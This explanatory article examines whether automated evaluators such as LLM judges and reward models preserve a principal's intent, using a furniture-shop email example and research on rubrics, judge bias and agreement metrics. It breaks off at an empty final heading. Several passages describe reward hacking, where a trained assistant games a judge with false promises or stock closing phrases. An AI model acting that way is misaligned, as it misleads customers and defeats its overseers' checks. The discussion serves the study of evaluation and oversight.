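# Automated evaluators in AI oversight: whether delegated scoring preserves the principal's intent

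## How scoring is handed to automated evaluators, and where intent can be lost

An automated evaluator is an AI system that scores, ranks or recommends on someone else's behalf. Developers use them to train language models, compare models, and check the output of models already in use. The principal is the person or organisation whose intent the scoring should serve, and the scored system is the AI system whose outputs the evaluator grades. Delegating the scoring saves the principal a great deal of work, but it also means relying on a second AI system to judge what the principal cares about.

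Suppose the owner of an online furniture shop uses a language model to answer four thousand customer emails a week. She wants it to solve customers' problems honestly and at a cost the shop can afford. Nobody at the shop has time to read all the replies, so she sets up another language model to grade them.

### Why people delegate scoring

The most obvious reason to delegate scoring is volume. *Results-Actionability Gap* (2026), a study of how practitioners evaluate products built on language models, cites earlier work in which practitioners report that human evaluation doesn't scale. Much of the problem is price. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook revised in September 2026, estimates that one human preference judgement costs about a dollar or more, sometimes above ten, and one AI judgement less than a cent. At a dollar each, human judgements of the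 shop's four thousand replies would cost about $4,000 a week, while AI judgements would cost less than $40.

Other outputs are hard to judge. Huyen points out in *How to Evaluate AI that's Smarter than Us* that a garbled book summary is easy to reject, but to check a coherent one, a person may have to read the book. That takes hours, while an AI judge takes seconds. Most people can spot an error in a first grader's arithmetic, but few can do so in doctoral mathematics. The shop owner could hire graders to handle a large volume of outputs, but money can't always solve the problem of difficulty, and a principal who can't judge the outputs has no easy way to judge the grades either.

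### What goes in and what comes out

*A Survey on Agent-as-a-Judge* (You, Cai and colleagues, 2026) represents an evaluator as a function, ŷ = J(x, C). The input x is the thing to be graded, such as a reply, a summary or the log of an agent's actions. C is the context, which includes instructions, often a rubric (a written list of criteria) and sometimes a reference answer. The output ŷ is a score, a preference between two candidates, or a written critique. Evaluators differ mainly in where the standard of judgement is located and how much evidence they can access.

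A reward model's scoring standard is encoded in its weights. Developers fit the model to a large set of comparisons between responses, without anyone having to write down why one response is better. The model learns to output a number, which developers then use as the reward in training. Under the usual formula, the Bradley-Terry model, the predicted probability that people prefer response A to response B depends only on the difference between their scores. If A scores a and B scores b, that probability is 1/(1 + e^(b − a)), which is 50 percent when the scores are equal and about 73 percent when A is one point ahead.

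An LLM judge is a language model prompted or trained to grade another system's output. Much of its standard is written in plain words in the prompt, where the shop owner can read and change it. Lambert reproduces a rubric for a request to suggest five obscure artefacts for a museum exhibit. The rubric has "hard rules" (exactly five artefacts, each from a different culture and period) and looser "principles" (language that stimulates curiosity). Qin, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *ImpossibleRubrics*, note that developers increasingly use rubrics generated by language models, both for training rewards and for grading.

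Both kinds of evaluator normally judge only the material they are given. Suppose a reply tells a customer that her refund went out on Monday. A judge that reads only her email and the reply can tell whether the reply is polite and clear, but not whether the refund went out, because that fact is in the payments system. You et al. use the term "agentic judge" for an evaluator that gathers such evidence. It chooses a check, runs it, considers the result, and may run more checks before giving a verdict. The tools in an earlier version of their survey include code execution, search engines and theorem provers. *Rubrics from the Task, Verdicts from Evidence* (2026) describes a recent example, a small judge that runs Python code to verify mechanical requirements (a word limit would be one) and relies on reasoning for criteria that concern meaning.

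Tools produced uneven gains when You and colleagues compared five agentic judges on three benchmarks. But those benchmarks mostly test whether a judge picks the response people prefer, so they are a poor test of whether it can find out a fact such as the status of a refund.

### Scores as training rewards

Reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) is the method that made automated scoring central to language models. It has three steps.

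1. Developers train a language model to follow requests.
2. People compare pairs of responses and mark the better one, and developers fit a reward model to these comparisons.
3. The language model writes new responses, the reward model scores them, and a learning algorithm adjusts the language model towards responses that score higher.

The scored system is called the policy while it learns in this way. People judge in step 2, and a machine provides the rewards in step 3. So delegation was there from the start, as Bai, Kadavath and colleagues (2022) observed in *Constitutional AI*.

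Reinforcement learning from AI feedback (RLAIF) also delegates step 2, the comparison of responses, to a language model. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical survey that shares its title with Lambert's book, describes the change as replacing the probability that a human prefers response y₁ to y₂, given the prompt, with the probability that an AI does. The rest of the procedure can stay the same, so any systematic difference between the two probabilities passes directly into the policy.

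Constitutional AI marked the shift to labels written by AI. Bai and colleagues, at the AI company Anthropic, wanted to train an assistant to decline harmful requests without any human labels for harm, so they wrote roughly ten principles for a model to apply. First, a model answered harmful requests, criticised its own answers in light of a principle, and rewrote them. When asked for help hacking into a neighbour's wifi, it recommended an app, then criticised that answer as an invasion of privacy, then rewrote it to advise against the hacking. The researchers trained a model on the rewritten answers. That model produced pairs of answers to further harmful prompts, and a language model chose the better answer in each pair according to a principle. The researchers combined these choices with human labels for helpfulness to train a reward model, then ran reinforcement learning as before.

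Crowdworkers found the resulting assistant less harmful, at a given level of helpfulness, than assistants trained on human labels. Part of that gap may come from a change in how crowdworkers judged answers. The earlier crowdworkers had rewarded evasive answers to harmful requests, while the later ones were told to prefer the less evasive of two equally harmless answers.

The change relevant to intent is in the form of the human input. RLHF typically used tens of thousands of separate human judgements, too many for anyone to read through and summarise, whereas ten principles fit on a page. Bai and colleagues conceded that they had picked the principles in a fairly ad hoc way, and that automation might obscure the decisions. Both concessions seem right, the second because hardly anyone will read the many thousands of rulings that a model makes under the principles.

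In *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023), human raters liked the summaries and helpful dialogue of models trained on AI labels about as much as those of models trained on human labels, and AI labelling cost less than a tenth as much. Lambert now calls RLAIF a default method in post-training, the stage that turns a raw language model into an assistant. In January 2026, Anthropic wrote in *Claude's new constitution* that its model Claude ranks possible responses for use in training later versions. Reinforcement learning is simplest where a program can check the answer, as in mathematics and coding. An LLM judge with a rubric extends it to essays and advice, but *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) notes that this approach depends strongly on the quality of the verifier.

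Companies still use human labels in training and, according to Lambert, treat them as a competitive advantage. Outside training, people were still more common graders than models in 2025. *Measuring Agents in Production* (Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues, 2025) surveyed practitioners who build AI agents. Of the 31 with deployed systems who answered the question on evaluation, 74 percent used human checking and 52 percent used a model as judge, including 39 percent who used both. The sample was small and drawn largely from the researchers' own networks, and the field moves quickly.

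### From the principal to a decision

A principal turns an intent into criteria, and the evaluator applies them to the scored system's outputs. A reviewer, the human who sees the score or recommendation, then makes or confirms a decision. At the furniture shop, the owner writes a page of grading instructions, the LLM judge uses it to grade the email assistant's replies, and a support manager decides whether each reply goes out. If the shop also trains the assistant on the grades, this week's scores shape next week's replies.

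The final score may replace human judgement or inform it. In reinforcement learning nobody looks at the individual rewards, and Huyen describes companies that show users only the responses an AI judge has passed. When the score is only advice, the manager sees "8 out of 10" beside a draft and makes up her own mind. Pan and colleagues found a similar division of labour among their case studies, with agents suggesting actions and experts approving them.

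A score may also decide which cases a human sees, which is called routing. In Pan and colleagues' case studies, the teams that used LLM judges, including one whose agent helps clinicians obtain insurance approval, sent low-confidence cases to experts and sampled some of the high-confidence ones at random. Routing depends heavily on calibration, the match between stated confidence and actual accuracy. If the judge is confidently wrong, the case reaches a person only if it is in the random sample. When people judge the sampled cases without seeing the score, the sample is a human audit sample, and their verdicts can serve as gold labels, the best available judgements for checking the evaluator.

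These uses overlap in practice. When a manager has four hundred drafts to approve before lunch, the score is officially advisory but in effect determines which drafts are approved.

### Intent, and the two agents who are supposed to serve it

Intent here means what the principal would approve on full consideration, not merely what she wrote down. In *Aligned with Whom?*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) list instructions, intentions, revealed preferences, informed preferences, interests and values as things an AI system might be aligned to. The definition used here is closest to informed preferences. The reason to use it is that people disown their own instructions when they see the results. Its drawback is that full consideration is hypothetical, so nobody can observe it. A gold label only approximates it, using the judgment of someone with more time or better evidence than usual.

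Drift from intent is a growing gap between what scores well and what the principal would approve on full consideration. If a judge makes the same mistake on the same share of replies every month, the principal may be able to tolerate it. Drift is worse because her past checks become less and less reliable as a guide to current scores.

Economists call the general form of this trouble the principal-agent problem. According to *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026), it arises when a principal delegates a task to an agent whose motivations differ from the principal's, so that the agent may withhold information or act against the original intent. Michael Jensen and William Meckling gave the classic account of its costs in 1976, and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies that account to AI. The principal spends money on monitoring, the agent spends money on reassuring the principal,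 and some loss remains because the agent's decisions still differ from those the principal would have made. A human agent may prefer leisure or perks, whereas *Data Governance* holds that an artificial agent has no interests of its own. That claim is open to doubt, but the problem remains even if it is true, because no principal can write out her objective completely, and the agent optimises the version she wrote while acting on information she never sees.

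The furniture shop has two agents acting for the owner: the email assistant and the judge that grades it. *Hierarchies and Bureaucracies* (Tirole, 1985) models this structure with a principal, a supervisor and an agent; its examples include a restaurant owner, a maître d' and a waiter. The supervisor produces nothing and only supplies information. For example, a production engineer inspects a sample of a worker's pieces and reports how many are faulty, while the principal sees only that the pieces have arrived. The supervisor may report dishonestly, so hiring one to solve the first agency problem creates a second.

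An LLM judge can lose the principal's intent without being corrupt. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026), a study that used LLM judges to assess models' reasoning about Romanian legislation, describes a "second-order agency problem" in which the monitor has limits of its own. If commercial models learn from similar data, the monitor may miss the most widespread failures. Korinek and Balwit divide delegation into three steps at which goals can go astray: working out what one wants, conveying it, and having the agent turn it into action. The shop owner has to convey her goals to two machines, and each can distort them.

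### Four places of loss

Intent can drop out of the chain through incomplete criteria, evaluator error, optimisation against the score, and deference by the reviewer.

Intent can first be lost when the owner writes incomplete criteria. She asks the judge to reward courteous replies that close the customer's ticket quickly. She doesn't mention that the problem should be solved, since to her that is the whole point of a ticket. The judge may apply her instructions correctly and still give full marks to replies that close the ticket without solving the problem. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an agent that is told to "resolve tickets quickly" and closes them unresolved.

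Even if she repairs the rubric, the evaluator can still make mistakes in applying it. When judging whether a reply solves the customer's problem, it might pass one that promises free collection of a broken wardrobe, a service the shop doesn't offer. A tired human grader would make mistakes too, but Lambert's rule of thumb is that human preference data is high in noise and low in bias, while AI preference data is low in noise and high in bias. Over four thousand replies, noise tends to average out, but a bias, such as a preference for longer answers, does not.

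Grading alone doesn't change the replies. Optimisation against the score begins when the grades are used to select them. Suppose the judge slightly overrates any reply that ends by saying how glad the shop is to have sorted everything out. Few replies end that way at first, but after training on the grades most of them might, including replies to customers whose problems haven't been sorted out. This is called judge exploitation, a form of reward hacking in which the policy's scores rise but its real quality does not. A milder version can happen without any training. If the owner keeps rewording the assistant's instructions until the average grade goes up, she is also searching for replies that the judge scores highly, and she will find some that score well without being good.

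The support manager should catch the remaining errors. She knows that the shop doesn't collect wardrobes, and she would have stopped the draft if she had read it without a score. But she sees the judge's 9 beside it and lets it through. This is over-reliance, which means following a wrong score when the reviewer would have judged correctly unaided. The damage can go beyond one annoyed customer, because the shop records her approval as a human judgement. If the owner later tests the judge against those records, the judge and manager will agree remarkably well, partly because the judge's scores influenced the manager's approvals.

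## Turning intent into criteria that an evaluator can apply

A principal can convey her intent to an evaluator through example judgements, a rubric, or a few general principles, each of which leaves out a different part of that intent.

Example judgements convey preferences that people can't put into words, but they leave out the reasons. Chopra, Shankar and colleagues (2026), in *Who's Keeping Score?*, describe a case from emergency triage, where 4 marks the most severe injuries. A language model gave a 4 to a child who was breathing fast and bleeding from the ears but had a pulse and made eye contact. Clinicians gave the child a 2. An evaluator that learns from the clinicians' score gets the right answer for this child, but the score doesn't show whether the pulse or the eye contact lowered it. More examples narrow the possibilities, but only for the kinds of case they include.

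A rubric states the reasons for a score, so the principal can read and dispute them. It leaves out whatever its writer took for granted, and often how qualities combine. *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores* (2026) turns an official essay-rating form into 20 checklist items. The form's top mark means "clear and consistent mastery", but an essay might pass nearly all the items without striking any reader as masterly. *SoK* (2026), a review of research on grading legal answers, warns that criteria fixed in advance may not capture weighing, judgement and persuasiveness.

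General principles, like the ten or so behind Constitutional AI, cover cases that no checklist includes, but the evaluator has to interpret them in each case. Any written guidance needs some interpretation, and careful people interpret it differently. In *A Judge Should Know What Changed* (2026), three annotators used a codebook to mark whether an edit changed a sentence's claim. The codebook didn't settle whether to count edits that only described something more precisely, such as changing "Etna" to "Etna, a volcano in Sicily". One annotator counted 32 of 46 such edits as changes, and the other two counted almost none. That annotator agreed closely with the others on the main batch, so carelessness probably doesn't explain the difference.

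### A reply that passes every item

Suppose a customer writes to the furniture shop that her wardrobe arrived with a cracked door. She asks for a new door before Saturday, when her mother is moving in. The email assistant drafts two replies.

Reply A greets Ms Okafor by name, apologises for the cracked wardrobe door, promises that the shop's team will look into it and write to her within ten working days, and invites her to get in touch about anything else. Reply B tells her in two sentences that a new door is leaving by courier today and will arrive on Friday, and that she can throw the cracked one away.

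| Item in the owner's rubric | Weight | Reply A | Reply B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Greets the customer by name | 1 | yes | no |
| Apologises | 1 | yes | no |
| Names the product and the fault | 2 | yes | yes |
| Says what happens next, and by when | 3 | yes | yes |
| Promises nothing outside shop policy | 2 | yes | yes |
| Invites further questions | 1 | yes | no |
| Total | 10 | 10 | 7 |

The judge has correctly followed the method that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) describes as standard: mark each item 1 or 0, add up the weights of the items met, and divide by the total available weight. Reply A therefore gets a perfect score, even though Ms Okafor's mother will receive a wardrobe with a cracked door.

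The owner adds an item worth 5 points for solving the problem by the date the customer needs. Reply B now wins by 12 points to 10, out of 15. *The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (2026) suggests testing such a rubric by calculating how much of the score a response keeps if it fails the essential requirement but meets all the others. Here, such a response keeps two thirds, so the owner makes the new item a condition, and any reply that fails it scores zero.

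Then the shop runs out of spare doors. An honest reply that says none will arrive before the 20th and offers a refund scores zero. A judge that can't see the stock list gives full marks to a reply that falsely promises a door by Friday. Each fix to the criteria was sensible but covered only the situation the owner had in mind when she made it.

Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) found a similar result in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a small model on medical questions with rubric scores as the reward, then had three frontier models compare its answers with those it gave before the training. The judges preferred the trained version on 85.8 percent of prompts when given the rubric, but without it they preferred the original on 78.4 percent, because the new answers were more complete but less accurate and far less concise. About 90 percent of the weight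 in the rubrics rewarded an answer for containing something, which is understandable because it is much easier to list what a good answer should include than all the ways it can go wrong. The judges without a rubric were also models, so the study doesn't show directly what doctors or patients would have preferred.

### Criteria written by models

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tested model-written rubrics on 1,147 pairs of responses in which the worse response was, for instance, longer, better formatted or more confident. For comparison, human annotators wrote a rubric of two to ten yes-or-no checks for each instruction, without seeing the responses. Gemini 3 Flash, acting as judge, agreed with human preferences 56.4 percent of the time with no rubric, 58.0 percent with its own rubric and 85.3 percent with the human one. Across seven models, accuracy was 22 to 28 percentage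 points higher with human rubrics than with the models' own.

In one pair, a user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" without giving an interest rate. The human rubric required the response to ask for the missing rate. The model's rubric checked the arithmetic, which would have been reasonable if the user had given a rate. As a result, the judge failed the response that asked for the rate and passed one that assumed 3 percent.

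The gap is probably smaller on ordinary material, because the researchers deliberately picked pairs that mislead a superficial judge. Expert guidance also helps. With it, *FinAutoRubric* (2026), a rubric generator for financial research, reproduced 61, 41 and 81 percent of the experts' criteria on three benchmarks, compared with 33, 33 and 46 percent for the best rival. *SoK* notes that earlier comparisons unfavourable to generated rubrics had not given the generator a reference solution, and leaves open whether expert review can close the gap at an acceptable cost. A model can write a decent rubric once someone has told it what matters, but the principal was hoping not to have to specify that.

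### Criteria drift

Even an expert may not know all her criteria when she starts. *Who Validates the Validators?* (Shankar, Zamfirescu-Pereira and colleagues, 2024) provides evidence for this from a study of the team's tool, EvalGen. The tool uses a language model to suggest criteria and write several candidate checks for each, either as code or as a prompt for an LLM judge. The user meanwhile marks a sample of outputs good or bad, and the tool keeps the checks that best match her marks. Nine practitioners who had built products on language models tried it for up to 40 minutes, most on a prompt for extracting well-known people and organisations from tweets.

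Participants needed criteria to grade outputs, but they discovered those criteria through the grading itself. Shankar and colleagues named this criteria drift. One participant said, "I think it's hard to know until you see it." Some participants added a criterion when they met a new kind of bad output. Others reinterpreted one they already had. For example, two first failed any output that included something other than a proper noun, then decided it was enough if most of the items were proper nouns. Some wanted to go back and change earlier grades.

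Shankar and colleagues concluded that criteria can't be completely determined before people judge outputs, but one short session with nine people is too little evidence to establish that. The researchers considered whether the criteria would have settled after another hour or two, but doubted it because the changes were responses to particular outputs. The change from "all" to "most" is also ambiguous. The participants may have realised what they had wanted all along, or they may have lowered their standards to what the model could do. Only the first brings the criteria closer to intent, and the researchers couldn't tell from the study which had happened.

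Later work by Chopra and colleagues supports part of the claim. They watched twelve practitioners refine a model's scores for patients, essays, products or CVs, and most again worked out their criteria as they read. One asked, "Are these criteria ever going to be exhaustive?" The study replicates the earlier finding on more varied tasks, but it isn't independent, since three of the original researchers took part. Participants had only 25 minutes with the tool, so the study doesn't show whether criteria eventually settle.

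In a larger study, *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation*, Zhang, Wang and Chen (2025) had 63 researchers rate research ideas in two rounds, typically about three weeks apart. The researchers were not warned that one idea would appear in both rounds. Agreement between each person's two ratings of that idea was only moderate (an intraclass correlation of 0.59, where 1 would be perfect), but the weight people gave to originality, clarity and other qualities did not change significantly. This suggests that criteria may be more stable over time than scores. However, the study gave participants eight criteria and no chance to add to them, and discovering new criteria is much of what Shankar and colleagues observed.

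*RubricBench*, by contrast, offers indirect evidence that people can settle many criteria before seeing any responses when the instruction is specific and the rubric writer is skilled. The people who wrote its human rubrics hadn't seen the responses, yet a judge using those rubrics got about 85 percent of difficult pairs right. Criteria drift is therefore best read as a claim about the criteria that people can't settle beforehand.

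For the shop owner, this means drafting a rubric, grading perhaps thirty real replies, revising the rubric and regrading the early ones. She should repeat this whenever the assistant changes, because a new assistant makes new kinds of mistakes. *MetaRubric* (2026) automates part of this by revising criteria during training as the policy's errors appear, while preserving what the initial rubric was meant to require. Such a procedure can fix a badly worded requirement but can't detect when the principal has changed her mind about what to require.

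### Where to put the people

*Human-in-the-Loop Nugget Annotation for Accountable LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Dietz, 2026) compares three ways of involving people. In one, the model proposes a judgement and a person corrects it, but Dietz objects that people who see the model's judgement first tend to go along with it. In another, people label outputs without seeing any AI scores. This removes the model's influence, but scoring a long answer with a single number is tiring, the number is hard to interpret, and the labellers' standards shift as they work.

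Dietz prefers a third arrangement, in which people write the criteria and the model only applies them. The criteria are "nuggets", single pieces of information that a good answer should contain or avoid. In her example, an expert reads several systems' reports on the avocado trade, in random order and without the systems' names. The expert highlights a passage about criminal groups in Mexico and notes "rise in criminal activity due to avocado popularity". A model rewords the note as a question that it can check against any report. The expert edits the wording, sees which passages would match, and files the nugget under "must have", "should have" or "avoid". The model then looks for every nugget in every report, but it may not propose nuggets itself.

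This design is attractive and accounts for criteria drift, because the expert chooses nuggets while looking at real outputs. But Dietz describes a prototype and reports no measurements, user study or comparison of the three arrangements. The objection to correcting a machine's proposals is based on other people's experiments, and the claims that the tool prevents deference and catches drift early are inferred from its design. The University of New Hampshire's *Which LLM-as-a-Judge Should I (Not) Adopt?*, a guide for developers, cites earlier work in which nuggets protected against a judge that shares the blind spots of the system it grades, provided that no AI had written the nuggets. It also says that getting people to give careful, accountable input is still an open problem.

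Other studies have tested the two halves of the arrangement separately. On the human half, the RubricBench results are strong evidence that people choose better criteria than models do. Shankar and colleagues ran a smaller comparison on a system that writes product descriptions. Four checks built on human-chosen criteria caught 73 percent of the bad outputs, while nine checks from a fully automatic method caught 49 percent. Both sets wrongly failed 39 percent of the good outputs. On medical transcripts the two methods tied, though the human-guided set had fewer checks. The researchers both chose the criteria and graded the outputs, which probably favored their own method.

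Automated scoring also depends on whether the model applies the criterion it receives. In *Judging LLM-as-a-Judge*, Bagaria, Sundaram and colleagues (2026) reversed the criteria for judging answers to health questions, which should have flipped each verdict between "pass" and "fail". The verdict flipped in only 16.8 percent of cases for answers from one model and 32.2 percent for answers from another. The judge, Qwen2.5-7B, is small and now old. Another small model wrote the reversed criteria, so some of the test items may have been faulty despite a manual check. Larger judges are much better at this. Mahmoud and colleagues found that GPT-OSS-120B agreed with the majority of a panel of frontier models on about 92 percent of individual criteria, in both medicine and science.

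An evaluator can also make mistakes when it combines rubric items into a verdict. In one *RubricBench* case, the judge noted that both responses failed an essential requirement, then chose one because it met four of the five items. A strong model can check the items, but the principal should decide in advance how to combine the results and which failures disqualify a response.

It also matters whether the person or the tool proposes criteria first. Eight of the nine EvalGen users were pleased that the suggested criteria matched what they wanted, and the experts who tested Chopra and colleagues' tool quickly came to trust the criteria it derived. On Dietz's view this is somewhat worrying, because a person who reads a plausible list may stop looking for what it leaves out. Neither study checked for this by asking people to write their own list first and then comparing it with the tool's, which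 would have been fairly easy to do.

### Whether a value judgement can be delegated

Dietz wants to leave the "open-ended normative decisions" to people. One argument for this is that some judgements are valid because of who makes them. A jury's verdict counts because jurors reached it, and a program that predicted every verdict correctly would not have convicted anyone. Another is that delegating a value judgement requires making one, because the principal has to choose whose values the evaluator follows and what it does when people disagree.

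The opposing view is that an evaluator only needs to predict what people would say. On this view, the owner's approval is a fact about the owner, and a machine that predicts it correctly judges as well as a person would. RLAIF depends on something like this assumption, since it uses the AI's preference in place of the human's.

The jury argument holds where a decision commits somebody. If the shop offers a customer money that its policy doesn't require, the owner has to approve the payment herself, even if an evaluator can accurately predict that she would. The argument doesn't extend to whether a reply answers the customer's question, because that doesn't depend on who checks. Human opinion does set the standard for courtesy, but a machine can still measure against that standard as long as someone checks its scores now and then.

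Delegation is a value judgement, but this doesn't count against delegation in particular, because hiring a support manager is one too. It does mean that someone should make the choice openly, and the phrase "what people would say" tends to hide it. Two practitioners in Shankar and colleagues' study had a rule against hashtags in the output. When a tweet contained #Nike, one wanted Nike left out, while the other wanted it kept without the symbol. The tool gave both of them the same check, which suited only the second. An evaluator that predicted the most common reading would have settled their disagreement without notifying either of them.

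One problem for the prediction view is that people's ratings can shift over time. Zhang, Wang and Chen fitted a model evaluator to researchers' first-round ratings and used it to choose ideas for the second round. Average ratings rose by 0.29 on a ten-point scale. But the rating of the repeated idea, which hadn't changed, rose by 0.44, and subtracting that shift eliminated the gain. The 95 percent confidence interval for the corrected change runs from −0.77 to 0.45, so a modest real improvement remains possible. The shift is a good reason not to treat one day's ratings as the truth, but it doesn't refute the prediction view, because an evaluator could predict a person's average opinion over several occasions.

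Cases that nobody has judged are harder for the prediction view. Many differ from past cases only in their details, like a cracked table instead of a cracked wardrobe, and the owner can check the evaluator's guesses by looking at a few. But suppose that, two months after the deadline, a widower asks to return an unopened, made-to-order bed that his wife chose, and the shop has never had such a request. On the prediction view, there is already a right answer, which is what the owner would say if asked.

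There may be no such answer yet. EvalGen's users formed some of their criteria by looking at outputs, and one user twice gave a bad grade only to stay consistent with earlier grades. If the owner works the same way, her ruling on the bed could depend on which other requests she happened to see that month. Her answer would create the rule, so an evaluator that answered first would be making the rule for her. Shankar and colleagues compare this to a court of law, where the criteria never fully settle because new cases keep arriving.

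In defense of prediction, a human employee would have had to guess too. Shops give their staff discretion because they have a rough idea of how the staff will use it, and because a manager can ask for reasons and reverse the decision. Shops could give an evaluator discretion on the same terms, but it might apply one mistaken guess to hundreds of requests before anyone checked. If its scores also train the assistant, the assistant's replies will come to follow that guess, and the owner will see fewer of the alternatives that might have changed her mind.

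Prediction is therefore good enough where people have already judged similar cases and mostly agree. The first few cases of a new kind should go to the owner, whose rulings the evaluator can then use to predict later ones. But somebody has to notice that the bed is a new kind of case, and at four thousand emails a week, the evaluator will usually be the first to read them.

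## Checking an evaluator against human judgement

The owner can't tell from the scores alone whether the judge handled the case of the widower's bed sensibly. She has to judge some of the same replies herself and compare her judgements with the scores. It helps to know which errors to look for.

### Position, length and self-preference

The order in which the judge reads two draft replies may affect which one it chooses. Running the comparison twice, with the order swapped, tests for this. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran this test for 21 judges on MT-Bench, a set of paired chatbot answers that human experts have compared. Over both orders, an unbiased judge should pick the first answer half the time. Claude Opus 4.6 was 0.4 percentage points away from half, GPT-5.4 was 8 points away, and Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, was 19 points away.

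Qwen 3 8B also gave almost identical verdicts when Norman and colleagues ran it again on the same pairs. A judge that always picks the first answer is perfectly consistent, so repeating a test can't reveal this bias. A good result on one task also doesn't guarantee a good result on another. Claude Haiku 4.5 was only 4 points away from half on MT-Bench. But on a set of summaries, *BayesJudge* (2026) counted 908 pairs on which the same model's verdicts were biased, and in 794 of them the model chose whichever summary came second, in both orders. The simplest remedy is to run both orders and count the pair as a tie if the verdicts disagree, which doubles the number of judgements needed.

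Longer answers also used to score higher than they deserved. Norman and colleagues found almost no such advantage, with a correlation below 0.011 between the difference in length and the verdict for every judge. That is surprisingly low, since better answers are often longer and even a fair judge should show some correlation. Their study also tested only one set of instructions. Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026), in *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, cite an experiment in which long answers scored well even when paired with unrelated questions, so it is too early to stop checking for length bias.

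Ansari and colleagues mainly study self-preference, a model's tendency to favour its own answers. Early measurements were hard to interpret. As *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) points out, a strong model may prefer its own answers to a weak model's simply because they are better. Ansari's team avoided this problem by comparing how different judges ranked the same answer. Eight models answered 620 questions from practising doctors, then each model ranked all eight answers without seeing which model had written each one. On average, a model ranked its own answer 1.22 places higher than the other seven did. Showing the models' names reduced this gap by 0.09 places.

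All eight models favoured their own answers, including the models whose answers ranked among the weakest. The other seven judges can be wrong, and a model may know something about a drug that they don't, but superior knowledge is unlikely to explain this pattern. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites evidence that judges also favour models from their own family. The shop owner should therefore pick a judge from a different developer than the one that made her email assistant.

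### Earlier scores

When a reply fails, the assistant may rewrite it and the judge may grade the new version with the old score still in its instructions. Kapetanovic, Altwlkany and colleagues (2026), in *Anchoring Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge Systems*, tested whether the old score matters. They prepared 20 tasks in summarising, code review, creative writing and factual questions, each with one fixed answer of competent quality. Eight judges scored the answers from 0 to 5 under three conditions:

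1. The judge saw only the task, the answer and the rubric.
2. It also read that the answer was a revision.
3. It also saw an attempt number and a "prior score", which the researchers had drawn at random from below the pass mark of 4.

The researchers ran each combination 100 times at each of four temperatures (settings for how random a model's output is), which came to 192,000 calls.

Seven of the eight judges gave lower scores in the third condition than in the first. Claude Sonnet 4.5's average fell by 0.71 points, GPT-4.1's by 0.41 and Llama 3.3 70B's by 0.03. Measured in standard deviations, Llama 3.2 3B's scores fell the most, by 0.71. The share of answers passed fell by 22 percentage points for Claude Sonnet 4.5 and by 14 for GPT-4.1.

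Kapetanovic and colleagues call this anchoring, after the human tendency to stay close to a number one has just seen. The second grade isn't independent of the first, but the name may not quite fit. On one creative-writing task they examined closely, GPT-4.1 responded nearly the same way to a prior score of 1.0 as to one of 3.9. Perhaps the judge takes any failed attempt as a sign of a weak answer, which would be reasonable if the prior score were real. All the prior scores were low, so the study doesn't show whether a high one would raise the grade.

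Showing an evaluator an earlier verdict does most harm when that verdict was wrong. The same researchers had GPT-4.1 recheck 222 messages that an older classifier had mislabelled. It corrected 21.6 percent of them when it couldn't see the old label and 11.3 percent when it could. On another 219 messages, a planted wrong label cut its accuracy from 76 to 68 percent. An instruction to ignore earlier information prevented that loss, but the same kind of instruction didn't reduce the shift in a separate test with numerical scores, so leaving the old score out is safer.

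Seeing the scored system's own decision can have a similar effect. In *Reliability of LLM Judges for Evaluating Entity Alignment*, Ravideshik and Kejriwal (2026) asked three models to rate a program's decisions about whether two database records described the same thing. The models' ability to tell right decisions from wrong ones ranged from 0.12 to 0.87, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. When the researchers hid the program's decision and asked whether the records matched, the models did much better, reaching 0.93 to 0.95 on difficult biomedical records. A judge checking a decision should probably make its own first.

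### What an agreement figure leaves out

Developers often justify using a judge by its rate of agreement with people. Suppose the shop's judge has graded 10,000 replies and passed 80 percent of them. People then grade a random sample of 200 without seeing the judge's grades.

| | People pass | People fail | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge passes | 67% | 15% | 82% |
| Judge fails | 3% | 15% | 18% |
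| Total | 70% | 30% | 100% |

The judge agrees with people on 82 percent of replies. That sounds good, but a judge that passed everything would agree on 70 percent. Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

κ = (observed agreement − chance agreement) / (1 − chance agreement)

Chance agreement is the rate at which two unrelated sets of verdicts with these pass rates would agree. Here it is 0.82 × 0.70 + 0.18 × 0.30, or about 0.63. κ is therefore about 0.52, where 0 means chance-level agreement and 1 means perfect agreement.

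Norman and colleagues found a large gap between agreement and kappa for all 21 judges on MT-Bench, where 85 percent agreement went with a kappa of about 0.48. They attribute the gap to chance agreement, but that can explain only part of it, because the chance rate they give, about a third, would make kappa 0.78. Their agreement figure also leaves out the pairs that people called ties, while kappa probably includes them.

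Kappa also doesn't show the direction of a judge's errors. The shop's judge gives a pass where people give a fail on 15 percent of all replies, and the reverse on only 3 percent, so it overrates the assistant by 12 points. Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) show in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that a judge with agreement r can overrate or underrate a system by as much as 1 − r. A judge with 85 percent agreement could therefore rank two systems in the wrong order even when their scores from people differ by almost 30 points.

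An automated judge can even reverse a whole ranking. Suppose it grades yes-or-no answers by comparing them with its own, and every system gets right all the questions the judge gets right, plus some that the judge gets wrong. The judge then marks systems down only for those extra correct answers, so the best system gets the lowest score. By contrast, Dorner and colleagues simulated a judge that was right only 60 percent of the time but erred at random, and it ranked models almost perfectly.

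Agreement also depends on what is being judged. Llama 3.3 70B ranked fifth of the 21 judges on MT-Bench, which records people's preferences, but twentieth on JudgeBench, which tests whether a judge can recognise objectively correct answers. A judge's agreement may also fall on outputs unlike those its developers tuned it on.

### Choosing among answers to the same question

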